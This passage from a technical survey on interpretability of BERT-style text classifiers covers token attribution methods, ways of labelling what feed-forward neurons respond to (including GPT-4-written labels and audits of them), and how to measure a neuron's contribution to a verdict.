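
Here s is the weighted sum that enters the neuron, including its bias, and s_k is the part of s that belongs to token k. The shares add up exactly to the neuron's activation. DecompX therefore produces token attributions for every feed-forward neuron while computing those for the class scores, although Modarressi and colleagues report only the latter.

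Here too, the bias has to be divided among the tokens. DecompX does this according to how strongly each token's part aligns with the layer's bias vector, whether in the same or the opposite direction. In the invented classifier, this splits a2's bias equally, so s is 1, θ is 1 and each word's share is 0.5.

These shares omit two kinds of influence. First, if a ReLU neuron is inactive, θ is zero and every token's share is zero, so DecompX cannot show that "great" and "amusing" turned a4 off. (With GELU, small shares remain.) Second, DecompX treats the attention weights as constants, so a token's share leaves out its effect on them. If "not" makes one position attend more to "good", the extra signal is counted in the share for "good".

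Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX on BERT-base models fine-tuned for four tasks. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, they masked the tokens with the highest scores and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. The average drop across different amounts of masking was 0.627 with DecompX and 0.340 with integrated gradients. When they kept only the top 10 percent of tokens, accuracy fell by only 2.64 points from 92.89 percent.

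Part of the advantage may come from the sign of the scores. For the gradient methods, Modarressi and colleagues ranked tokens by the length of a vector, which mixes tokens that support the predicted class with tokens that oppose it. When they left the classification head out of DecompX, they also had to rank by length, and the fall shrank from 0.627 to 0.288, a smaller fall than with integrated gradients. Leaving out the head also discards other information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign.

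When DecompX left out the feed-forward blocks, its figure on SST-2 dropped from 0.627 to 0.494. On QNLI, where the classifier judges whether a sentence answers a question, the figure barely changed, from 0.453 to 0.452. So how much a token attribution loses by ignoring feed-forward neurons depends on the task.

### Learned masks

An analyst can also search for the smallest set of tokens that preserves the output, instead of scoring tokens one by one. De Cao and colleagues show a problem with this method using a small network that decides whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The search always ends with a single 8, because a lone 8 gives the same answer as the full sequence, but the network had to count all the 8s and 1s to solve the task. They use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of assuming that a token played no part in the computation because removing it doesn't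 change the output.

Their alternative, DiffMask, trains a second, small network to decide which tokens to keep. It reads the classifier's hidden states up to a chosen layer and outputs a mask value z_i for each token, which is 1 for a token to keep and 0 for a token to replace with a learned baseline vector b:

x̂_i = z_i·x_i + (1 − z_i)·b

Training minimises the number of tokens kept over a whole dataset while holding the classifier's output for x̂ within a set distance of its output for x. Because a hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, the masks are random during training, and the second network adjusts the probability that each mask value is exactly zero. A token's final score is its probability of being kept.

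One small network makes these decisions for every passage, so it cannot search each passage for a subset that happens to work. On the counting task, DiffMask gave equal weight to all the 8s and 1s once it had access to the layer where the model being explained had filtered out the other digits. De Cao and colleagues had worked out the correct attribution for that layer, and DiffMask's average divergence from it was 0.00, compared with 0.27 for both integrated gradients and exact search.

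On the BERT-base sentiment classifier, DiffMask masked 46 percent of input tokens without lowering the F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall. It masked determiners, punctuation and pronouns, and mostly kept adjectives and nouns.

A mask shows which tokens the output depends on, but not whether they raise or lower it. The mask also depends on what the second network learns. If that network identifies full stops as unnecessary, this does not prove that the classifier stopped using them at the same layer. For neurons, the larger obstacle is the amount of training. The training condition would have to refer to one neuron's activation instead of the classifier's output, so masks for all of DistilBERT's neurons would require up to 18,432 training runs or a method that shares training across neurons.

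### Planting a known answer

The methods disagree on real classifiers as well as on invented neurons. Bastings and colleagues show a BERT model's prediction on one SST-2 sentence for which the gradient's length gave the token "eastwood" the highest score, gradient × input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one.

To find out which scores to trust, researchers trained classifiers whose most important tokens they already knew. They invented tokens, inserted them into copies of real examples, and set the copies' labels by one of three simple rules. In the single-token shortcut, one token determines the label. In the token-in-context shortcut, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the ordered-pair shortcut, the order of two tokens determines the label. The extra examples made each training set 20 percent larger.

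They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test sets where every example contained a shortcut, the BERT classifiers were at least 99.7 percent accurate, while classifiers trained without shortcuts were at chance. A good attribution method should therefore rank the planted tokens first. The table shows the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked one or two for BERT. Each range covers results on film-review sentences, full IMDb reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity.

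| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

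The simplest method performed best, and the choice of baseline mattered far more than the number of steps. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients scored the same as gradient × input, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made no difference. The table's figures for integrated gradients use the class score before conversion to a probability. Using the probability instead lowered precision in most cases with the mask-token baseline.

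These rankings do not carry over to other networks. On an LSTM, gradient × input identified all the single-token shortcuts, and the gradient's length identified only about half of the planted tokens in two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the additions that form BERT's residual stream make its gradients less noisy.

The BERT results also call for caution because each figure comes from one trained model and one run. The planted tokens completely decide the label, whereas a real review usually contains many weak clues. The winning method can find "not" but does not show whether it raised or lowered the score. The method would also give every token zero for a neuron such as a4, which both adjectives have switched off.

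### Changing the initialisation

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested whether attributions stay the same under a change that hardly affects the verdicts. They trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of the layers above the pre-trained encoder. They did this for BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa on four datasets, and the two classifiers in each pair agreed on the vast majority of predictions.

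For passages on which both classifiers agreed, Zafar and colleagues took the top-scoring quarter of tokens from each and divided the number of shared tokens by the number in either set. For a BERT pair on SST-2, integrated gradients gave an overlap of 53 percent. As a comparison, they kept one trained classifier's encoder and gave the layers above it fresh random weights. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the overlaps were:

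| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. KernelSHAP estimates each token's average effect on the output across many subsets of the other tokens. For a2, the exact average is 0.5 per word, because adding "not" has no effect on its own but adds 1 when "good" is already present. Only KernelSHAP clearly distinguished a second trained classifier from a randomised one.

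Zafar and colleagues conclude from these results that the methods fail both tests, but the evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Two classifiers can reach the same verdict from different words, particularly when a review praises a film repeatedly. Faithful attributions would then differ too, and Zafar and colleagues mention this redundancy as a possible cause. The randomised classifier shared its entire encoder with the trained one, so some overlap in the gradients is expected. The first comparison does show that the words highlighted for one fine-tuned BERT can't be treated as a property of the task, or of every BERT with the same accuracy.

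They also replaced tokens with the unknown-word token, starting from the highest-scoring, until the verdict changed. On the trained BERT for SST-2, this took 22 percent of the tokens with KernelSHAP, 38 percent with integrated gradients, 50 percent with the plain gradient and 61 percent in random order. The plain gradient, measured here by its length, did best on planted shortcuts, but the two tests measure different things. KernelSHAP has an advantage in the replacement test because it also works by removing tokens, while a list ranked by gradient length includes words that oppose the verdict.

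When Zafar and colleagues ran the removal test on the randomised BERT, all the methods still beat random order. An attribution can therefore pass such a test without reflecting anything the top layers learned from the labels. The 0.627 for DecompX comes from a similar test, so it would be useful to compare it with the result for a randomised classifier.

### Recent work and single neurons

Gradient heat maps are harder to interpret when the classifier has been trained to produce them, as in *ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-style classifiers to detect toxic Chinese text. These models split text into single characters, so gradient scores tend to scatter over parts of a phrase. The researchers used a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to mark the toxic phrases. They added a penalty whenever the gradient at a marked character did not exceed the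 gradient at an unmarked one by a set margin.

The complete method, which includes other components, raised the accuracy of a Chinese RoBERTa on one dataset from 82.7 to 83.8 percent. The resulting heat maps are still true gradients of the new classifier. But because the classifier was trained to make them agree with human judgement, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that it bases its verdict on those phrases.

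*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also studies shortcuts in text classification. Its method identifies the attention heads that matter for a shortcut, then splits their output into a score for each token. This is closer to tracing a neuron because it starts from an internal component, but attention heads combine vectors by weighted addition and have no counterpart to the feed-forward block's σ.

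Nearly all the BERT tests described here score attributions of the classifier's output. A planted token that decides the label must affect the class scores, but it need not affect any particular neuron, so a method's success or failure on planted shortcuts is only indirect evidence of how well it works for neurons. For example, integrated gradients with a padding baseline may do better on a neuron in layer 2 than on a class score twelve layers up, because there is little computation between the neuron and the words.

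An analyst can check an attribution for a single neuron by replacing words in the input and measuring how the activation changes. If DecompX or a gradient attributes a neuron's activation at the separator mainly to "not", replacing "not" should change that activation more than replacing other words does. If it doesn't, either the attribution is wrong or another word is redundant with "not". Replacing both words together can help to tell which.

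## Naming what a neuron responds to

An attribution explains one activation on one passage. A neuron that fires on "not good" in a review might respond to negation, to disappointed reviewers or to short sentences, and researchers need other passages to tell which. They therefore run the model on thousands of texts, sort the texts by the neuron's activation and read those at the top, called the neuron's top-activating examples. If these examples have something in common, the researchers record it as the neuron's label.

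Geva and colleagues studied feed-forward keys in their Wikipedia language model by retrieving the inputs that activated a key most. As Vijayakumar describes, human experts then looked for patterns in those inputs. The method needs few resources and no predefined list of concepts. However, the experts see only texts from the corpus, and only those that activate the key most strongly.

### The interpretability illusion for BERT

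Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested whether a neuron's label that fits one corpus also fits another. They ran BERT-base without fine-tuning on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from the QNLI dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels from the Toronto BookCorpus. They represented each sentence by its CLS vector after the last layer and treated each of the vector's 768 numbers as a "neuron".

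The paper's main example is neuron 221. The Quora sentences that activated it most strongly asked what particular songs mean, which suggests a label such as "song titles". In the QNLI passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in September 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat.

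To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for one coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-number space, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set, looking for any property that several of the sentences shared, such as topic, wording or length.

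| Sentences shown | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for one coordinate | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Two people usually agreed that there was a pattern, but the patterns changed with the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four datasets. They write that they annotated 25 coordinates, but their counts for the separate datasets also add up to 25. The 25 may therefore be sets of sentences, in which case the average is based on fewer than 25 coordinates.

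The first of their three reasons for the illusion is that each dataset covers a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify which dataset most sentences came from using their CLS vectors, so the four datasets occupy different regions of the vector space. The most extreme sentence in one region therefore need not resemble the most extreme sentence in another.

The second reason explains why there is any pattern at all. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences farthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and share a topic. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among a coordinate's top sentences with the distances from each top sentence to its nearest neighbours. The two distributions overlapped more for coordinates with a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for those without one (0.010). The difference supports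 their explanation, but an overlap of 0.026 is too small to show that local clusters are the main cause.

The third reason is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

A few odd sentences also appear in many of the top-ten lists. Among the Quora questions, one about a lyric by the rapper Dr. Dre was in the top ten for 56 coordinates, and the 1 percent of questions farthest from the others filled 48 percent of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left these questions out.

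Some patterns did hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five equal groups by activation and checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of coordinate-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent showed one in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce across all four. These trends come from the whole range of activations, so a reader could easily miss them in a list of ten top sentences.

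Vijayakumar counts this study among the seven on feed-forward layers, but its units are hidden-state coordinates. Narrow datasets and over-eager annotators would cause the same trouble for a feed-forward neuron. The finding that random directions did as well as single coordinates may not transfer, because the wide feed-forward layer has a privileged basis. The study also didn't test a fine-tuned classifier, in which training on labels may have given the CLS vector a few strong and consistent directions. Someone would have to repeat the experiment on the 3,072 neurons of a fine-tuned feed-forward layer to find out whether the result holds there.

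### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron's label can also change with the corpus because the neuron responds to several things. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to multiple concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective" (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to superposition, in which the network spreads each feature over a combination of neurons.

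A small invented classifier for shop reviews shows how this works. Its two neurons, n1 and n2, must represent three features. The margin is again the positive score minus the negative score.

| The review contains | n1 | n2 | Margin = 2·n1 − 3·n2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| praise for the product | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| a complaint about delivery | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| a demand for a refund | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A later layer can recover all three features from the activations of the two neurons, n1 and n2. ReLU(n1 − n2) is 1 only for praise, ReLU(n2 − n1) only for a delivery complaint, and ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1) only for a refund demand. This fails when a review contains both praise and a delivery complaint, because the activations are then (1, 1), the same as for a refund demand. The error matters little if such reviews are rare.

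Suppose an analyst labels n1 using a corpus without refund demands. Every top-activating review contains praise, so "praise for the product" is a correct label for that corpus. In a folder of letters to customer service, the top examples would all be refund demands. Together, n1 and n2 signal a refund demand, but an analyst who used the first label when examining one would see n1 at full strength and wrongly conclude that the classifier had detected praise and ignored it.

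*DUNE* (2026) describes real cases from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model from Google. Neuron 139 responds both to web styling and to conversational prose, and neuron 543 both to mathematical notation and to everyday prose. An automatic test of labels gave these neurons scores of 0.64 and 0.93. A high score is evidently compatible with a neuron that responds to two kinds of text. (*DUNE* splits such neurons into subunits, and sparse autoencoders replace them with a larger set of learned features; a later section compares these units with neurons.)

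### Labels as logical formulas

A combination of words may describe a neuron that no single word can. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for such combinations in a classifier for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Their classifier encoded each sentence with a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads in both directions, and passed the result through two dense layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons. They studied the second layer, which feeds directly into the class scores. Each neuron has one activation per sentence pair.

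Their building blocks were simple facts about a pair: whether the premise or the hypothesis contains one of 2,000 common words or a certain part of speech, and how many words the two sentences share. A formula joins such facts with AND, OR and NOT, and a further operator extends a word to its five nearest neighbours in meaning. To measure how well a formula fits a neuron, they used intersection over union:

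IoU = (pairs where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pairs where at least one of the two holds)

If a neuron is active on 100 pairs, a formula is true of 120, and both hold for 60, the IoU is 60/160, or 0.375. The search started with single facts, kept the ten best, extended each with another fact, kept the ten best again, and so on. Mu and Andreas ran it on 10,000 pairs from SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, and left out neurons that were active on fewer than 500 pairs.

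Many neurons followed crude rules. Unit 39 fired when the hypothesis contained "nobody", with a few exceptions (IoU 0.465). Unit 870 fired mainly when "man" was in the premise but not in the hypothesis (IoU 0.123). Other neurons responded to "sitting" or "sleeping", or to a large overlap between the sentences.

An IoU score has to be read alongside its formula. Mu and Andreas introduce these results with four neurons, and they call the highest-scoring one (0.586) unclear. Its formula requires that the premise contain a noun and that the hypothesis not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every premise contains a noun, so the formula is true of most pairs and will fit any neuron that is usually active. Scores also rise with formula length, even beyond length 30. Some of that rise may be due to chance, because the search picks whichever formula best fits the same 10,000 pairs used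 to score it.

Formulas can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. In an image classifier, Mu and Andreas found a unit whose best formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The images all had vertical rails, but the list of concepts had no entry for them. When they inspected 128 units of that network by hand, they judged that 69 percent had learned a meaningful combination and 31 percent responded to at least some unrelated things. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) raises the same concern about text, since a model may learn concepts that no linguist has defined.

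Mu and Andreas then tested whether a classifier is more accurate when neurons with good labels are active. For each neuron, they measured the classifier's accuracy on the inputs that activated it. Accuracy was somewhat higher for neurons with better-fitting formulas in the image network (r = 0.31), but markedly lower in the inference classifier (r = −0.60). They argue that judging two sentences correctly takes more than a rule about single words, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably tracking a shortcut. The correlation does not show that these neurons cause the errors, and a different list of concepts could reverse it, but it is evidence against treating a clear label as a sign that the classifier works properly.

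Mu and Andreas also used the labels to find ways to fool the classifier. Unit 39 has a positive weight to "contradiction" and a negative weight to "entailment". In one pair, the premise describes three women preparing a meal and the hypothesis reads "The ladies are cooking." Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." The correct answer changed from entailment to neutral, but the classifier answered "contradiction". Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis, to activate a neuron for couch-related words, had the same result.

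A successful edit confirms that the classifier is sensitive to the word, which Mu and Andreas found using the label. It does not isolate the effect of unit 39, just as deleting "not" did not isolate the effect of a3 in the first section's invented classifier. Mu and Andreas made their example edits by hand and do not measure how often such edits succeed. They also warn against treating these explanations as causal proof.

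### Labels written by a language model

Reading top examples by hand is too slow for a whole network. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. One copy of GPT-4, the explainer, received text excerpts with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024) recount in *Automated Interpretability*.

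A second copy, the simulator, received only the label and some text, and guessed the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The label's score is the correlation between these guesses and the real activations. Most scores were low. Feldhus and Kopf report that about 1,000 neurons reached 0.8, while Huang and colleagues, whose audit is described below, report 1,700. Either count is less than 1% of the neurons. According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did, and scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised the label using the neuron's activations on them.

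In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of these labels, drawn at random from those that scored at least 0.8. They interpreted each label as a strict claim that the neuron has a positive activation on every text that fits the label and on no other. The neuron can violate this claim by failing to activate on a text that fits or by activating on one that doesn't, and each kind of error needs its own test sentences.

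To find false positives, where the label fits but the neuron stays inactive, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To find false negatives, where the neuron fires but the label does not fit, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it. They checked the sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

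On average, a neuron fired on 64 percent of the texts that fitted its label (precision), and the label covered 50 percent of the texts that activated the neuron (recall), for an F1 score of 0.56. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

These labels still fit their neurons better than chance, since labels paired with random neurons scored 0.00. Bills and colleagues claimed that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's behaviour at the top of its activation range. This test is stricter because it counts every activation above zero, so a label that describes only the strong ones scores lower.

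The original score could miss these errors because it used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five drawn at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001", which is wrong about half of the cases it covers. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5 percent, so the label will almost always get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, the original score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1. Part of the reason may be that all of the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but within that range a higher score did not indicate a more accurate label.

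Labels can also be vague. More than 30 percent of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only toppings, so an analyst who wants to defend it can choose whichever reading fits the next example.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons that the labels pick out. If some neurons carry the year in a prompt that asks which year follows 2023, giving them the activations they have for 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers swapped activations this way for groups of neurons on several tasks, including unit conversion, verb tense and capital cities. Groups chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as random groups, except for labels about numbers, which did somewhat better. Groups chosen by their measured activation on the relevant words did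 much better than those chosen by label or at random. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

When GPT-4 turned the recorded activations into phrases, it lost much of their information about which neurons mattered, so explaining a verdict with such labels may lose it too. This result comes from next-word prediction in GPT-2 XL, and a fine-tuned BERT with two classes might behave differently.

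### Newer labelling methods

According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), most later work builds on the pipeline of Bills and colleagues. Some researchers fine-tuned smaller models to write the labels. Others described a neuron by what it promotes as well as by what activates it. One method takes texts from the top 1 percent of activations, sorts them into five groups and labels each group. Because the number of groups is a setting, even a neuron with a single meaning gets five labels.

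*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does not fix the number of labels in this way. A language model first writes a broad description of a neuron's top texts, keeping every plausible cue. The system then breaks the description into single conditions and groups similar ones. It rewrites a label for each group over several rounds, using the correlation between predicted and real activations as feedback. The table gives the results for feed-forward neurons in four layers of each model.

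| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting the labels raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer, but even the best correlation, 0.66, accounts for less than half of the variance in the activations. Liu and colleagues score the labels on texts that the system did not use to write the first drafts, but if those texts guided the rewriting, part of the gain comes from fitting to them. The number of concepts depends on how finely the system groups conditions, so the table does not prove that Llama's neurons have twice as many meanings as Gemma's. These scores cannot be compared with the 0.56 of Huang and colleagues, which measures yes-or-no agreement instead of correlation.

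*ADAG* (2026) writes two descriptions of each neuron, one of the text that triggers it and one of the continuations it makes more or less likely. A classifier has no continuations, so the second description would instead give the class the neuron favours. The first would need to change for BERT, because *ADAG*'s instructions tell the labelling model that an activation can depend only on earlier words. That is true of the language models *ADAG* studies, but in BERT an activation can also depend on later words.

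### Labels for a stated range of inputs

A label that fails on novels or Wikipedia can still be useful for a classifier that handles only film reviews. Bolukbasi and colleagues allow for this with dataset-level concepts, which are directions that have a consistent meaning within one dataset's region of the vector space but not elsewhere. On this view, the mistake is to leave out the range where the label applies. "Responds to negated praise" is a claim about all text, whereas an analyst can test the narrower claim "responds to negated praise in English film reviews, at activations above 2".

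Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) address the illusion in a related way in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models, and chose neurons whose output weights match the embedding of a particular word. They expect such neurons to behave consistently because each one promotes its matching word. They also took their texts from the Pile, a mixture of books, code, academic papers and other sources. Each of the 50 sets of top examples they checked came from at least two parts of the Pile, and 37 came from three to five.

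A mixed corpus makes it harder for one narrow source to fill the top-ten list. The argument about output weights is weaker, because a neuron can promote the same word in response to different things in different texts. Neo and colleagues found that separate attention heads activated the same neuron for "number" in rankings ("number one") and in identification numbers ("passport number"). Similarly, a late neuron in a sentiment classifier might always push towards "negative" but respond to sarcasm in one review and to a complaint about the price in another.

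A label with a stated range should first be tested on new data from within that range. For film reviews, this data should come from another website or decade, because labelling on one half of a corpus and testing on the other leaves the same quirks in both. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns of a medical classifier with a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but actually responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. The wrong label would appear correct on more images from that hospital, so exposing the error requires images from another. The paper offers mathematical guarantees of when a label can be trusted, but guarantees based on sampled inputs can only cover similar inputs.

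The analyst also needs examples from the middle of the neuron's range, because the passage whose verdict needs explaining will rarely be among the neuron's top ten. Suppose the top examples have activations near 5 and all contain negated praise, while the passage has an activation of 1.2. The examples support the label "negated praise" only near 5, and at 1.2 the neuron may respond mostly to the word "only". Neo and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at maximum activations, and Feldhus and Kopf call for labels that allow a neuron to represent different concepts at different strengths. A simple check is to draw texts from several bands of activation, hide the activations, and have someone judge which texts fit the label. If the share that fits falls to the corpus average in the passage's band, the label does not apply there.

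Counterexamples are the hardest part to do well, because easy ones prove little. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses a language model to write texts that should activate a neuron and texts that should not, with instructions to make the latter completely unrelated to the label. The label "negated praise" would pass such a test even for a neuron that responds to all criticism, since the neuron would fire on "not good" but not on a text about gardening. Near misses are more informative. For this label, they include "good", "not bad", "terrible" and "not a comedy", which each have some elements of negated praise but not the combination.

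The analyst should also look for texts that activate the neuron but don't fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did. If these texts lead to a better label, the final test of that label should use new examples, because the old ones were used to write it.

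## Measuring a neuron's contribution to the verdict

Even an accurate label describes only what activates a neuron. The neuron's effect on the verdict also depends on its output weights and on what the network computes afterwards. For a neuron in the last layer, an analyst can calculate this effect almost directly from the weights. For neurons in earlier layers, researchers usually estimate it with gradients.

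### Direct contribution

Take a sentiment classifier with two classes, and let u be the positive class's row of weights minus the negative class's row. The margin m is u·x′ plus a constant, where x′ is the final vector at CLS. A margin above zero means a positive verdict. (For a negative verdict, the verdict margin is the same number with its sign reversed.)

The last layer produces x′ by normalising h + FFN(h). Written out, layer normalisation is

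LN(v) = γ ⊙ (v − mean of v) / s + β

where s is the standard deviation of the entries of v, γ and β are the learned scale and shift, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. FFN(h) is a sum of terms a_i·c_i, one per neuron, so the margin also contains one term per neuron:

direct_i = a_i · k_i / s

k_i = u · (γ ⊙ (c_i − mean of c_i))

Because k_i does not depend on the passage, an analyst can compute it once for each of the 3,072 neurons in BERT-base's last layer, and then needs only s and the activations at CLS for each new passage. The neurons' terms do not add up to the whole margin. The rest comes from constants and from h, which carries everything the earlier layers and the last attention block have added.

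The invented classifier from the first section has no normalisation, and its three neurons have k values of 2, −4 and 0. Their direct contributions on "not good" are therefore the +2, −4 and 0 calculated in that section.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies the same kind of projection at the CLS position of a transformer that classifies elliptic curves by rank. Its formula splits the score difference into contributions from attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The heads together accounted for less than 15 percent of the variance, which suggests that the feed-forward blocks accounted for most of it in that model.

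### Normalisation, poolers and later layers

Dividing by the recorded s makes the terms add up correctly, but removing a neuron would also change s. Suppose the vector has only two entries, neuron p adds (2, −2), neuron q adds (1, −1), and nothing else contributes. The sum (3, −3) has a standard deviation of 3 and normalises to (1, −1). With u = (1, −1), the margin is 2, of which p contributes 4/3 and q contributes 2/3. Without q, the vector would be (2, −2), which also normalises to (1, −1), so the margin would still be 2.

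With 768 entries, normalisation rarely cancels a neuron's effect completely, but it can make the scores of even neurons with small outputs misleading. If removing a neuron lowers s by 1 percent, all the other contributions grow by about 1 percent. This changes a margin of 5 by about 0.05, which may be more than the neuron's own contribution.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for attention heads in GPT-2 Small. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream, normalised again and recorded the change in the correct word's score. The direct contribution, calculated with the recorded s, differed from this change by 49 percent of its average size. The error was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without layer normalisation.

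The sign and pattern of direct contributions may be more reliable than their size. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares the two calculations for the most important neurons in one feed-forward layer and finds that the results differ only in size.

The error is easy to avoid for a last-layer neuron. The analyst can subtract a_i·c_i from h + FFN(h) at CLS, normalise again and apply the classification head, without running the rest of the network.

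This recalculation also works when the head is nonlinear. BERT's pooler multiplies the CLS vector by another matrix and applies tanh, which flattens as its output approaches −1 or 1. Hugging Face's standard DistilBERT classifier has an extra layer with ReLU instead. With either head, no fixed direction u converts the CLS vector into a margin. An analyst can use the head's slope for the current passage, but a tanh unit with an output of 0.99 has a slope of only 0.02. A large change in that unit's input could have a much greater effect than an estimate based on the slope.

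Neurons in earlier layers at CLS also have a direct contribution, because the residual stream carries their output to the end. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) writes the output vector of a BERT-like model as an exact sum of terms for the input, the feed-forward blocks, the attention heads and the biases, each rescaled by the normalisations that follow it. But the sum does not show how one term influences another. A layer-3 neuron might add 0.1 to the margin directly and also activate a layer-10 neuron that subtracts 2, and the −2 would be counted entirely under layer 10. Neurons at other positions have no direct contribution if only CLS feeds the head.

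Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, distinguish "value neurons", which contribute directly to a prediction, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. They point out that most methods based on a single run of the model find only value neurons, and propose a separate method for finding query neurons.

### Gradient × activation

Backpropagation takes account of all the routes from a neuron to the margin. It gives ∂m/∂a_i, the rate at which the margin changes as the activation a_i changes. Multiplying this by the activation estimates the neuron's contribution:

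score_i = a_i · ∂m/∂a_i

The analyst runs the passage through the complete classifier, saves the input to each W_out with a hook, and runs one backward pass from the margin. The backward pass gives the slope for every neuron at every position, so scoring all of BERT-base's neurons takes little more computation than scoring one.

The backward pass should start from the margin, not the probability. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is below 0.007 when the margin is 5. Starting from the probability would therefore shrink every neuron's score as the classifier became more confident. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) also starts from the scores before softmax, partly because gradients vanish for confident predictions, but acknowledges that its method then misses mechanisms that suppress an answer. The margin helps with this because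 it is the difference between the two class scores, so it falls when a neuron raises the other class's score.

Gradient × activation can be too small or too large. Suppose that m = min(a, 1) and the neuron's activation a is 2. The slope is zero, so the score is zero, although setting the activation to zero would lower the margin from 1 to 0. This is saturation. Now suppose that m = ReLU(a − 1) and a is 1.1. The slope is 1 and the score is 1.1, but the whole margin is only 0.1. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, use examples of both kinds to argue for a different method. (Their printed formulas contain slips, which the versions here correct.)

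### Conductance

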